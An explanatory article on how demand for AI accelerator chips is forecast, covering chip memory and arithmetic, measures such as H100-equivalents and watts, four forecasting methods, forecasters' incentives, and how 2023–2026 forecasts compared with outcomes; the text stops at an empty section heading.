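# Forecasts of AI Chip Demand and the Durability of Today's Accelerator Designs

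## What an AI accelerator is and what the forecasts count

An AI accelerator is a data-centre chip that does the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, the mathematical models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as those Nvidia and AMD sell. GPUs are programmable parallel processors originally designed for computer graphics. Others are custom accelerators, which a large user designs for its own needs, often with a partner's help. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium are the best known custom accelerators. Companies use both kinds for training, which sets a model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour), and for inference, which runs the trained model to produce answers.

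Manufacturers use forecasts of how many AI accelerators buyers will want, and how much computing power those chips will supply, to size their factories. Utilities use them to plan power lines, investors to value companies, and AI researchers to estimate how large future models can be. Most forecasters assume, explicitly or implicitly, that the accelerators of the 2030s will resemble those of 2026. This assumption needs checking because the dominant computing hardware has changed before. Checking it is difficult because both "resemble" and "how many chips" can have several meanings.

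### Inside the chip

A language model is mostly a long sequence of matrix multiplications, as Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*, explains. Multiplying matrices means multiplying a great many pairs of numbers and adding up the products, so the core of an accelerator is a block of multiply-accumulate units, small circuits that each multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Inference Memory System Tradeoffs* gives the usual formula for peak speed:

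operations per second = number of multiply-accumulate units × cycles per second × 2

The factor of 2 is included because a multiplication and an addition count as separate operations. XPU.pub infers that Google's seventh-generation TPU, the TPUv7 or Ironwood, arranges its units in grids of 256 by 256. One grid has 65,536 units, and at a billion cycles a second (a round number for illustration) it would do about 131 trillion operations a second. The peak figure on a specification sheet is calculated this way, so it assumes that every unit is busy in every cycle. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* points out that this never happens when a chip is serving users.

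Memory is the main reason. Each accelerator has a little very fast memory on the processor die and much more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in stacks of dies beside the processor. A large model's parameters do not fit on the processor die, so they sit in HBM. According to Srivastava, Modi and colleagues, the GPU has to read all the parameters from HBM again to produce each new token, which is a word or word fragment.

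*Google TPUs Series* lists the sixth-generation TPU v6e at 1,836 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with HBM that delivers 1,640 billion bytes a second. The chip can therefore do about 1,100 operations in the time it takes one byte to arrive. Generating a token for a single user takes roughly two operations per one-byte parameter, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators avoid this by serving many users at once, so that the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them, but each user then waits longer.

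Links between chips matter for a similar reason, since the biggest models must be split across many accelerators that constantly exchange results. *Google TPUs Series* puts the v6e's links at 800 billion bytes a second, about half the speed of its HBM. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) reduces hardware to four quantities: arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the delay between chips. That leaves out software, which can change results a lot on the same hardware. Nvidia's software work raised results in the September 2026 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, by up to 1.6 times since the previous round, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026).

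### Number formats

A chip uses a fixed number of bits to store each value. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, eight bits 256, and four bits only 16. Neural networks still work surprisingly well with the coarser rounding that comes from using fewer bits.

A multiplier for numbers with fewer bits takes up much less silicon, so designers can fit more of them on a die, and each byte from memory carries more numbers. Halving the bits usually doubles the peak speed. The v6e, for example, does 918 trillion operations a second in 16 bits and exactly twice that in 8. A manufacturer can therefore double the headline speed of a new chip by quoting it in 4 bits when the old chip's figure was in 8.

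### From wafer to data centre

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced processors, prints the circuits on a disc of silicon called a wafer and cuts the wafer into dies. Memory makers produce the HBM separately. Advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS, then joins processor dies and HBM into one unit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divides the cost of making a TPU into four parts: the logic die, the HBM, the packaging, and a remainder for power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that a TPUv7 costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make.

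Assemblers mount the packaged chip in a server with ordinary processors and networking. In one estimate cited by Epoch AI, these additions made an eight-GPU H100 server cost about 38% more than its GPUs alone. The servers then go into racks in a building with power and cooling. A shortage at any step holds up all the later ones, so forecasters who start from wafers can reach a different total for the same year than those who start from HBM.

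### Four levels of hardware form

People ask whether today's architecture will last as though an accelerator had only one. It helps to separate four levels.

The lowest level is device technology, the physical means of computing. Every accelerator in wide use switches electric currents in silicon transistors. A photonic chip, which multiplies with light, would change this level. Peake counts photonic designs among those in serious development, but not among those that have reached real deployment.

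Memory arrangement means where data is stored and how it reaches the arithmetic units. Groq, a start-up whose team Nvidia took over in a $20 billion deal, designed a processor that stores the parameters in on-chip memory and has no HBM. *AI Hardware Memory Systems SRAM vs DRAM Inference Architecture* estimates that on-chip memory has about 200 times the bandwidth for the same power. But each die holds so little of it that a large model needs a great many chips.

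Processor design is the layout of the arithmetic units and the way programmers control them. Google changed designs when it moved neural-network inference from general-purpose processors to its first TPU, which had 29 times their throughput, according to figures Peake repeats.

Accelerators also work as part of a larger system. Nvidia's H100 typically went into servers of eight GPUs, while most of the Blackwell chips that succeeded it go into racks where 72 GPUs work as one machine. System design can also change what a fixed set of chips achieves. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes an Nvidia arrangement in which one group of GPUs handles the memory-heavy phase of inference and another handles the arithmetic-heavy phase. This raises utilisation without changing the peak specification.

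The durability of today's accelerator designs differs by level. The typical complete system of 2023 stopped being typical within about two years. Among processors, GPUs and TPUs have coexisted for a decade. HBM remains the standard memory, though designs that use on-chip memory instead now have paying customers, and no alternative to silicon transistors has been deployed. A forecast of demand for TSMC's wafers therefore depends mostly on silicon remaining in use, and much less on whether GPUs or TPUs win. Forecasts of HBM sales depend on HBM remaining the standard memory, and forecasts of Nvidia's revenue on buyers continuing to prefer its processors.

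### Dollars, units, H100-equivalents and watts

Forecasts also differ in what they count, and there are four common choices.

Dollars are the easiest unit to observe because listed companies publish their revenue, but they are a poor guide to computing power when suppliers' prices differ widely. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, an Nvidia B200 costs about $37,000 and a TPUv7 about $11,700. Per unit of peak 8-bit speed, the B200 is nearly three times as expensive, though the true gap is smaller because Google bears much of the TPU's design cost itself. If buyers moved from GPUs to custom accelerators, total chip revenue could fall while capacity rose.

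Unit counts are less reliable than they seem. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of six million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI worked out that he was counting dies, and since each package contains two, he meant three million GPUs in the usual sense. For most suppliers, nobody outside the company knows the number, so analysts estimate it by dividing revenue by an assumed price. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a bug that made the Nvidia prices in this calculation too high and the resulting chip counts too low. Epoch AI's first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 was 2.5 million chips, about 1.8 times the figure Amazon later disclosed.

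The H100-equivalent is a unit meant to let different chips be added together. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the same figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. "Dense" means the peak figure excludes any speedup from skipping zeros. A TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a million of them are about 2.3 million. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It chose 8-bit operations because, as far as it can tell, the major labs now use 8-bit formats for both training and inference.

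Watts have become a common unit because electricity limits how many chips a site can run. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, even ranks systems by how many AI agents they can serve per megawatt. A figure in gigawatts may cover only the chips or the whole facility. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's rated power by the number of chips, and it notes that the whole facility typically draws about twice as much. Converting a power forecast into a compute forecast also requires assuming a particular chip. If a data centre draws one gigawatt and half of that reaches the accelerators, it could run about 520,000 TPUv7s at 960 watts each, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. With actual H100s, at 700 watts each, it could run about 710,000.

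The four measures can change quite differently over the same few months. The table shows how they changed in two sets of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates.

| Purchases | Units | H100-equivalents | Chip watts | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPUs, first to fourth quarter of 2024 | +22% | +133% | +49% | +43% |
| Nvidia GPUs, first to second quarter of 2025 | −15% | +12% | +5% | +3% |

Google's purchases rose from about 500,000 TPUs in the first quarter to 609,000 in the fourth. Over the year, the v6e began to replace the v5e, which has less than a quarter of its peak 8-bit speed. By the fourth quarter, the v6e made up 28% of the units and 57% of the capacity. Nvidia's unit sales fell because the United States banned exports of the H20, a cut-down chip for China, in April 2025. Each H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, so losing 209,000 of them reduced capacity very little, while sales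 of far more powerful Blackwell chips grew. The counts are rough, and most of Epoch AI's ranges span a factor of about two, but units and capacity keep changing at different rates. Josh You (2026) estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026 while their capacity doubled.

### What the H100-equivalent misses

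The H100-equivalent measures only peak arithmetic performance. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor die as the H100 with more and faster memory, so it counts as exactly one H100. Yet Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports that the H200 has up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput on a 70-billion-parameter model. In Epoch AI's table, the B300 has roughly 100 gigabytes more memory than the B200 and costs about $6,000 more. The two have the same H100-equivalent rating, so buyers who pay for the extra memory appear to be overpaying for arithmetic.

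Epoch AI has responded with a second measure, an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year by this index, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times.

Useful output, the newer measure, is not a straightforward replacement for the H100-equivalent because it depends heavily on how operators run the machine. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives November 2026 results in which Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform produced 48,929 tokens a second with 1,536 simultaneous requests and 804 with five. Output also changes with the model and the software, so Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* treats any test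 on a real model as a snapshot. The H100-equivalent does not change when a programmer improves the code. It seems a reasonable unit for adding up hardware of broadly similar design, but a bad one for comparing an HBM chip with a chip that has none.

### Demand, orders, shipments and operation

Demand is the quantity that buyers would purchase at a given price, and it can't be observed during a shortage. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes demand as still exceeding supply in November 2026, so recent sales show how many chips factories could make and give only a lower bound on how many buyers wanted. A forecast that extends the sales curve is therefore a projection of supply, even if it is labeled "demand".

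Orders come earlier than sales, sometimes by a year or more. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Broadcom, the American firm that turns Google's TPU designs into finished chips, took a $1 billion order from an unnamed customer for delivery in late 2026. Less firm commitments come even earlier. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Hock Tan said he expected Meta to deploy 3 gigawatts of custom accelerators by the end of 2028. Meta had ordered only 1 gigawatt, with deliveries to start in the second half of 2027, so a headline could fairly report either 3 gigawatts or 1.

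Chips may sit unused after they ship. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) reports that Broadcom expects to ship $350 billion of AI semiconductors in two years, but that Tan warned customers might not deploy all of the corresponding 30 gigawatts in that time, because they might lack memory or finished buildings. Epoch AI tries to count chips that suppliers have delivered, whether or not they are running, but the distinction is not always clear in company announcements. Amazon announced in February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or running. Epoch AI used that number as its estimate of deliveries to the end of 2025 and suggested a margin of perhaps 10% to allow for the uncertainty.

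## How forecasts of chip demand are built

Forecasters estimate demand for AI chips in four main ways. Some start from what a chip vendor expects to sell, and others from what the vendor's customers plan to spend. Market researchers usually count chips and multiply by a price, and a few forecasters start from the work people will want AI to do. Each method makes an assumption about future hardware, which is easy to overlook because it is built into an ordinary number such as a price or a percentage.

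### Vendors' guidance and order books

Nvidia first publicly forecast its results a full year ahead in August 2026, when it issued guidance of about 70% revenue growth for fiscal 2028 (roughly February 2027 to January 2028). On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress said that supply limited this figure and that customers' own forecasts pointed to sales roughly doubling.

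In effect, the company compares what customers say they will buy with what suppliers can deliver, takes the smaller amount, and values it at planned prices. In August, suppliers could deliver less than customers said they would buy, which is why Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Nvidia caps its own growth at 70%* that the number "is not a demand forecast".

In November Nvidia raised the figure by five points to about 75%, and the expected fiscal 2027 revenue it applies to had also risen. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, $7.8 billion above the midpoint of its August guidance. If revenue in the following quarter is the $130 billion Nvidia expects, fiscal 2027 will total about $424 billion, up from $216 billion in fiscal 2026. Growth of 75% would then take fiscal 2028 to about $741 billion. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand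 Holds* (2026) notes that the $130 billion quarter includes an extra week, so growth over an equal number of weeks would be nearer 79%.

Chipmakers base their guidance partly on order books, which, like Broadcom's, mix firm orders with looser promises. Amazon's cloud division is deploying 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over about two years, while OpenAI's "existing and planned" commitments come to about 12 gigawatts. Buyers who fear a shortage also sometimes order more than they need.

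Analysts also look at the backlog of cloud companies, which is the value of services that customers have agreed to buy but have not yet received. Kress put it at $2.5 trillion in November, up from about $2 trillion three months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026). A cloud company can meet those contracts with Nvidia's GPUs or its own custom accelerators, and some of the work may need no accelerator at all. The backlog is therefore more useful for forecasting overall computing demand than demand for any one chip.

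Nvidia's purchase commitments are firmer evidence. These are contracts to buy parts or pay for manufacturing capacity, often long before Nvidia's customers pay for the finished product. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* puts them at $279 billion on 26 July 2026, up from $119 billion a quarter earlier, mainly because of memory. By 25 October they had reached $390 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026).

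Nvidia would lose money on these contracts if the sales never came, so they are stronger evidence than a remark on a call, but only of what Nvidia believes. In July they also covered only part of the forecast. Nvidia expects a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods) of 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028. At that margin, each dollar of costs supports about $3.60 of sales, so the $87 billion of commitments due that year would support roughly $316 billion of revenue, less than half the $741 billion forecast. The rest would have to come from inventory, parts that arrive before the year begins, and contracts Nvidia had not yet signed.

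As of July, Nvidia had another $88 billion due in fiscal 2029 and only $12 billion after that. Memory accounts for most of the increase, so Nvidia is largely betting that accelerators will keep needing a lot of memory until about January 2029. Its guidance for fiscal 2028 hardly depends on whether accelerator design changes in the 2030s, because the products exist and Nvidia has ordered many of the parts, so the guidance doesn't help predict such a change.

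### Adding up customers' capital spending

A second group of forecasters begins with the buyers. They add up the capital spending that the largest cloud and internet companies, the hyperscalers, have announced, and multiply it by the share that goes to chips:

chip revenue = capital spending × share spent on chips

Kress told analysts in August that the top five hyperscalers would spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Nvidia's share of that spending is harder to find, but one way to estimate it is from the cost of a data centre. Huang said on the same call that a gigawatt of data centre now costs about $60 billion, of which $40 billion can go to Nvidia if the customer buys its newest platform, Vera Rubin. Applying that two-thirds share to the 2027 spending gives $867 billion.

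Past sales suggest a much lower share. Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers was $48.7 billion in the quarter to July 2026. Four such quarters would total $195 billion, or 24% of $800 billion. Applying 24% to the 2027 spending gives about $317 billion. The same spending plans can therefore produce a forecast of $317 billion or $867 billion, depending on how the forecaster chooses the share.

The gap has several causes. Hyperscalers also buy custom accelerators and AMD's GPUs, and they spend on things other than AI. Most of what Nvidia sold them in mid-2026 was from the Blackwell generation, for which Nvidia puts its revenue at only $25 billion per gigawatt. Huang said that buyers must now secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead, so part of one year's spending goes to buildings for a later year's chips.

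Accelerator design affects these forecasts by changing the share of spending that goes to chips. Nvidia's revenue opportunity per gigawatt was $18 billion with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and has more than doubled in two generations to $40 billion. Much of the increase comes from products other than GPUs, since the $40 billion also covers general-purpose processors, networking and the Groq inference chips. A forecaster who had kept the Hopper-era share would now underestimate revenue by more than half, even with the right number of gigawatts. The forecast could as easily be too high if hyperscalers move to cheaper custom accelerators, because chips would then take a smaller share of the same budget.

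This method also misses buyers outside the top five. Customers that Nvidia doesn't class as hyperscalers accounted for $40.3 billion, or 45%, of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July. They include governments, ordinary companies and "neoclouds", firms such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips. Adding their spending to the total can count the same chips twice, once when a neocloud buys them and again when a hyperscaler pays to rent them.

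### Units times average price

Market research firms usually estimate how many chips each supplier will ship and multiply that by an average price. SemiAnalysis sells one such forecast, built from shipments to more than 60 customers. DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) forecasts shipments of 25.95 million units in 2027, a rise of 64.5%. In that forecast, shipments of custom accelerators more than double to 15.26 million and exceed GPU shipments for the first time, while Nvidia's shipments grow by 18.2% to 9.10 million.

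Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average price for its Vera Rubin systems (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*), so comparing a unit forecast with a revenue forecast is a useful check. If Nvidia's units grow by 18.2% and its revenue by 75% over nearly the same period, revenue per unit must rise by about 48%. This is plausible, because revenue per gigawatt rises by 60% from Blackwell to Vera Rubin, and Kress said that price increases would take effect early in fiscal 2028. But one of the two forecasts may be wrong, and outsiders can't yet tell which.

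The hardware assumption enters a forecast through the average price, which can change with the mix of chips even if no individual price does. Suppose every GPU costs $37,000, Epoch AI's rough price for a B200, and every custom accelerator costs $11,700, its rough price for a TPUv7. DIGITIMES' growth rates imply that custom accelerators are 46% of units in 2026 and 59% in 2027, so the average price falls from about $25,400 to $22,100. Units grow by 64.5% but revenue by only 43%, from $401 billion to $574 billion. A forecaster who kept the 2026 average price would predict $659 billion for 2027, about 15% too much.

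The price per unit also depends on what counts as a unit. Nvidia puts its revenue from about 1.5 million GPUs at a planned campus in Ohio at $150 billion to $200 billion. This is $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, roughly three times the B200 price above. The Ohio systems will be newer, which explains part of the difference, but most of it probably comes from the processors and networking that Nvidia sells with each GPU. Multiplying a count of bare chips by the revenue per GPU for whole systems would roughly triple the estimated size of the market.

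### From tokens to chips

The fourth method ignores the sellers and starts from use. A forecaster estimates how many people or programs will use AI and how many tokens they will consume. The next step is to convert the tokens into arithmetic operations, and the operations into chips:

chips = tokens per year × operations per token ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds per year)

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches, averaged over the whole year, idle hours included.

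If a billion people each used 100,000 tokens a day, counting their prompts, the model's hidden reasoning and its answers, they would use 3.65 × 10¹⁶ tokens a year. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, would need 200 billion operations per token, or 7.3 × 10²⁷ a year. At 20% utilisation, a chip with a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the H100's 8-bit speed, performs 1.26 × 10²² operations a year, so meeting this demand would take about 580,000 chips.

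These inputs are illustrative. The table shows how far the answer moves when one or two of them change.

| Change from the example | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| None | 580,000 |
| The model uses ten times as many parameters per token | 5.8 million |
| The chip has 2.3 times the peak speed, like a TPUv7 | 250,000 |
| The chip has 2.3 times the peak speed, but utilisation falls to 10% | 500,000 |
| Use rises 15-fold | 8.7 million |
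| Use rises 100-fold | 58 million |

The last two rows use Huang's estimate, given to analysts, that an AI agent probably needs 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using a model directly. This range matters more than anything else in the table. Without agents, the example occupies fewer than 4% of the roughly 15.8 million accelerators that DIGITIMES' figures imply for 2026 alone. Training, larger models and spare capacity for busy hours would account for some of the rest, but usage justifies current purchases only if people use agents heavily or are expected to.

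But better hardware needs less power for the same work. Kress said that Vera Rubin delivers 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the system before it, without naming the model or the response speed behind the figure. If that ratio held for all work, moving every user from direct use to agents, and every data centre to Vera Rubin, would multiply the power needed by between 0.5 and 3.3. Nvidia's two figures are therefore consistent with the world needing either more capacity or less.

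They leave out price. Kress also said that the cost per token falls by a factor of 35. People use more of something when it becomes much cheaper, so the number of tokens per year depends partly on the speed of the chip. A forecaster who puts a faster chip into the denominator without changing the number of tokens assumes that the lower price won't affect use.

A change in memory arrangement would make utilisation harder to estimate. The formula counts only arithmetic, so forecasters account for time spent waiting on memory by lowering the utilisation figure. They can base that figure on experience for HBM chips, but there is much less experience with designs that keep parameters in on-chip memory, and an HBM chip's utilisation could be badly wrong for them.

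The formula gives the number of chips in service, but vendors want to know annual sales, which are the increase in that number plus replacements. Suppose the need doubles from 580,000 chips to 1.16 million in one year, then grows by 50% to 1.74 million in the next, and no chip retires. Vendors would sell 580,000 chips each year, so sales would not grow in the second year. If the need grew by only 30% that year, sales would fall by 40%. A workload forecast that is right about use can therefore be very wrong about sales.

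SemiAnalysis sells a variant that starts from AI companies' revenue and converts it into a number of accelerators. Revenue is easier to observe than tokens, but the conversion requires an assumption about how much revenue each chip can generate, which changes whenever the price of tokens does. Both versions are hard to check against Nvidia's sales because, as Blackwood notes, Nvidia doesn't report training and inference separately.

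### Where forecasters draw the market's edge

Two forecasts for the same year can differ several-fold and still be consistent with each other. Each of the four amounts below could appear in a headline about spending on AI hardware in 2027.

| What the forecaster counts | Amount |
|---|---|
| Capital spending of the top five hyperscalers | $1,300 billion |
| All Nvidia revenue, fiscal 2028 | $741 billion |
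| High-end cloud accelerators, at the two chip prices used above | $574 billion |
| Custom accelerators only, at $11,700 each | $179 billion |

The largest amount is about seven times the smallest. The first amount includes buildings and power equipment but covers only five buyers. Nvidia's total covers graphics cards, networking and perhaps $20 billion or more of general-purpose processors, but none of its competitors' chips. It also assumes no sales of AI processors to Chinese data centres, whereas a world forecast would have to include what China buys from its own suppliers. DIGITIMES counts only "high-end cloud" accelerators, so it omits cheaper chips and those used outside the cloud.

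The value of custom accelerators is also ambiguous, because Google, for example, doesn't pay a market price for its own TPUs. A forecaster can value a TPU at what Google pays its suppliers or at what a comparable GPU would cost. Using the GPU price would more than triple the value of the custom chips in the table's last row. As more buyers design their own chips, this choice will increasingly affect the estimated size of the market, even if the amount of computing stays the same.

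### Who makes the forecasts

Vendors know the most about their own orders, but they also gain the most from optimism. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares rose by more than 4% after the August guidance, which was about $100 billion above what analysts expected. Huang said Nvidia published the forecast because suppliers, customers and shareholders are all committing resources and should see the same numbers. Sharing a forecast can help make it come true, since a memory maker that trusts the forecast will build the factory Nvidia needs. Vendors also have a reason to be cautious, because investors punish companies that miss their own guidance.

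Nvidia's forecast depends partly on customers it helps finance. The company has invested nearly $50 billion in AI labs and agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations at the Ohio campus, where OpenAI will be the tenant. It has also promised some neoclouds a minimum income for part of their capacity. Critics call this circular financing, because money or credit from Nvidia comes back as orders for its chips. Kress answered that the risk is limited, since other customers could use the same hardware. In August, she expected the labs that Nvidia supports in this way to bring in roughly a quarter of the next year's business. If that share still holds, about $185 billion of the $741 billion depends on those labs.

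Banks and research firms have similar but weaker incentives. A Goldman Sachs analyst questions Nvidia's executives on earnings calls, and the bank is one of six firms with which Nvidia plans to raise over $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Goldman earns more if construction continues, though banks are supposed to keep research separate from financing, and the overlap isn't evidence that anyone has biased a forecast. SemiAnalysis lists hyperscalers, semiconductor companies and investors as the buyers of its accelerator forecast. These buyers pay for accuracy, and most of them also stand to gain from growth. Any research firm can also choose a wider market to forecast, which makes its headline number larger without introducing an error.

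Expert surveys and prediction markets could in principle supply a more neutral view. The closest thing to a regular survey is the average of analysts' estimates, which in August differed from the company's forecast by $100 billion. Analysts rely heavily on company guidance, so their agreement adds little information once they have revised their estimates to match it.

A prediction market, where traders buy contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs, needs a published figure to settle its bets. Nvidia's revenue would work, and a market on it could provide a probability that sales will fall far short, which guidance does not. Traders could also bet on Epoch AI's estimates of unit shipments or world computing capacity, but they would then be forecasting Epoch AI's methods as well as the actual quantities.

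## How accurate demand forecasts have been, in this boom and in earlier ones

Most forecasts of AI hardware sales from 2022 to 2025 were too low, and several were less than half of what forecasters now expect for the same year. The next forecast could still be too high. Makers of telecoms equipment also outsold expectations for years in the late 1990s, until their orders collapsed in 2001.

Published comparisons often mix outcomes, such as reported sales for a finished year, with revised forecasts. Only an outcome can prove a forecast wrong, because a revised forecast may turn out to be worse than the one it replaced.

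### Forecasts compared with outcomes

The chip sales in the table come from Bajarin's *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (July 2026), a retrospective by the market research firm Creative Strategies on forecasts from 2023 and 2024. Some of those forecasts were its own, and others came from firms it doesn't name. The capital-spending figures cover Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and come from *AI Capex to Hit $1 Trillion* (2026) by Kindig, an investment analyst who owns Nvidia shares.

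| What forecasters predicted | Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome relative to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chip sales, 2024 | January 2024 | $645 billion | $630.5 billion | −2% |
| All chip sales, 2025 | January 2024 | $718 billion | $795.6 billion | +11% |
| Memory sales, 2024 | Late 2023 | $130 billion | $165 billion | +27% |
| Capital spending, 2024 | Not given | $200 billion | $250 billion | +25% |
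| Capital spending, 2025 | September 2024 | $253 billion | $410 billion | +62% |

The forecast for the whole chip market was the most accurate, partly because errors in its parts can cancel out. Memory sales in 2024 were $35 billion higher than forecast, yet total chip sales were about $15 billion lower than forecast. The two forecasts came from different models, but together they suggest that sales of other chips were well below expectations. A forecast of total sales can therefore be accurate even if it misses a large shift towards AI.

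A modest error in the forecast level of spending can also be a large error in its forecast growth. The 2024 capital-spending forecast was only $50 billion too low, but it implied 30% growth, and spending grew 62%.

The most striking miss in the retrospective is a June 2023 forecast that sales of AI computing chips would grow about 31% a year, from $43 billion in 2023 to $125 billion in 2027. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to April 2026 was $75.2 billion, 60% of the forecast for all of 2027. Two quarters later, it was $107.6 billion, or 86%. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the first nine months of fiscal 2027 totalled about $272 billion.

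That revenue includes networking and complete systems, which the 2023 forecast left out. But even if half of it came from those products, Nvidia alone would have sold $136 billion of AI chips in nine months. Nobody can score the forecast until 2027 is over, but only a collapse in sales could now make it right.

Other forecasters came closer. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, predicted in mid-2023 that the market for AI accelerators would reach about $150 billion in 2027, and raised the figure to $400 billion that December. Current forecasts for 2027 are mostly above $550 billion, so both of her forecasts now look too low, even though AMD sells accelerators and had an interest in predicting a large market.

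### Forecasts compared with newer forecasts

Most of the very large errors people quote are revisions to forecasts. The figures in the next table come from Bajarin, except for the early forecast of 2026 capital spending, which is from Kindig, and the companies' latest guidance, which is from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

| What forecasters predicted | Old forecast | Newer forecast | Ratio |
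|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging capacity, 2025, wafers a month | 25,000–30,000 (August 2023) | Over 80,000 (January 2025) | 2.7–3.2 |
| Sales of network switches for AI, 2027 | $8.5 billion (June 2023) | $15.2 billion (May 2024) | 1.8 |
| Memory sales, 2026 | $214 billion (2024) | $550–570 billion (July 2026) | 2.6 |
| Data-centre capital spending, 2027 | $500 billion, worldwide (May 2024) | $1,180 billion, seven companies (July 2026) | 2.4 |
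| Capital spending of four companies, 2026 | $284 billion (September 2024) | $720–740 billion (October 2026) | 2.6 |

The last row is close to an actual result, because by the end of September 2026 the four companies had already spent over $515 billion, 81% more than the old forecast for the full year.

Other rows are much less certain. Bajarin puts 2026 memory sales at $550 billion to $570 billion, but Kindig, writing less than two weeks later, cites a forecast of $889.3 billion. The two figures differ by nearly 60%, even though more than half of 2026 was over by then. Creative Strategies gives two figures for its 2027 accelerator forecast, $720 billion and $770 billion, so the old $125 billion forecast is low by a factor of 5.8 or 6.2.

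Some of the retrospective's comparisons also overstate the support for its argument. In July 2024 a forecaster expected the average rack to draw 40 kilowatts by 2030. Bajarin compares this with the 120 to 142 kilowatts that Nvidia's newest racks draw, but most racks in service are older and draw less, so the forecast may still prove roughly right.

Analysts' capital-spending forecasts rose in many small steps. According to Goldman Sachs, the consensus for 2026 rose from $465 billion to $527 billion during one round of quarterly results in late 2025. In August 2025, Morningstar reported estimates that Microsoft would increase its spending by $7 billion in 2026, Google and Amazon by $9 billion each, and Meta by $25 billion, for a total of $50 billion. The companies' guidance now implies an increase of about $320 billion.

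Banks revised their forecasts just as quickly. In January 2026, Goldman Sachs expected $629 billion of AI capital spending in 2027 (Fortune, 2026). By August, its forecast for 2027 was $1.01 trillion, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same companies.

The most widely repeated statistic on these revisions comes from a Barron's analysis published on 23 August 2026 and reprinted as Dow Jones' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026). It found that consensus estimates of fiscal 2027 capital spending had risen by an average of 183% since analysts first made them, compared with an average revision of 33% over the previous decade.

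The 183% is a simple average of five companies: Alphabet (266%), Oracle (262%), Meta (162%), Amazon (147%) and Microsoft (78%). Oracle counts as much as Amazon, which spends far more. The usual 33% means that analysts were raising their first estimates by a third even in ordinary years. But cloud companies grew almost continuously in that decade, so it can't show how accurate the same analysts are in a slump.

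In November 2026, by contrast, the prominent forecaster SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of world spending on AI accelerators by 28% for 2028 and by 40% for 2030, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). The cut came only 11 days after its previous release, according to 456X Semi-AI's *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (2026). The main reasons were slower growth in AI labs' revenue and tighter financing for data centres. Delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity also contributed.

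This too is only a revised forecast, and other forecasters disagree. In October, TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, raised its forecast of 2027 growth in capital spending at nine large cloud companies from 50% to 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Nvidia raised its guidance four days after SemiAnalysis cut its forecast. SemiAnalysis now expects buyers to spend $627 billion on accelerators from all suppliers in 2027, less than the roughly $741 billion in fiscal 2028 revenue that Nvidia's guidance implies. Nvidia's total covers more than accelerators, but one of the two forecasts could easily be wrong.

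### Predictions of a slowdown, and of rapid adoption

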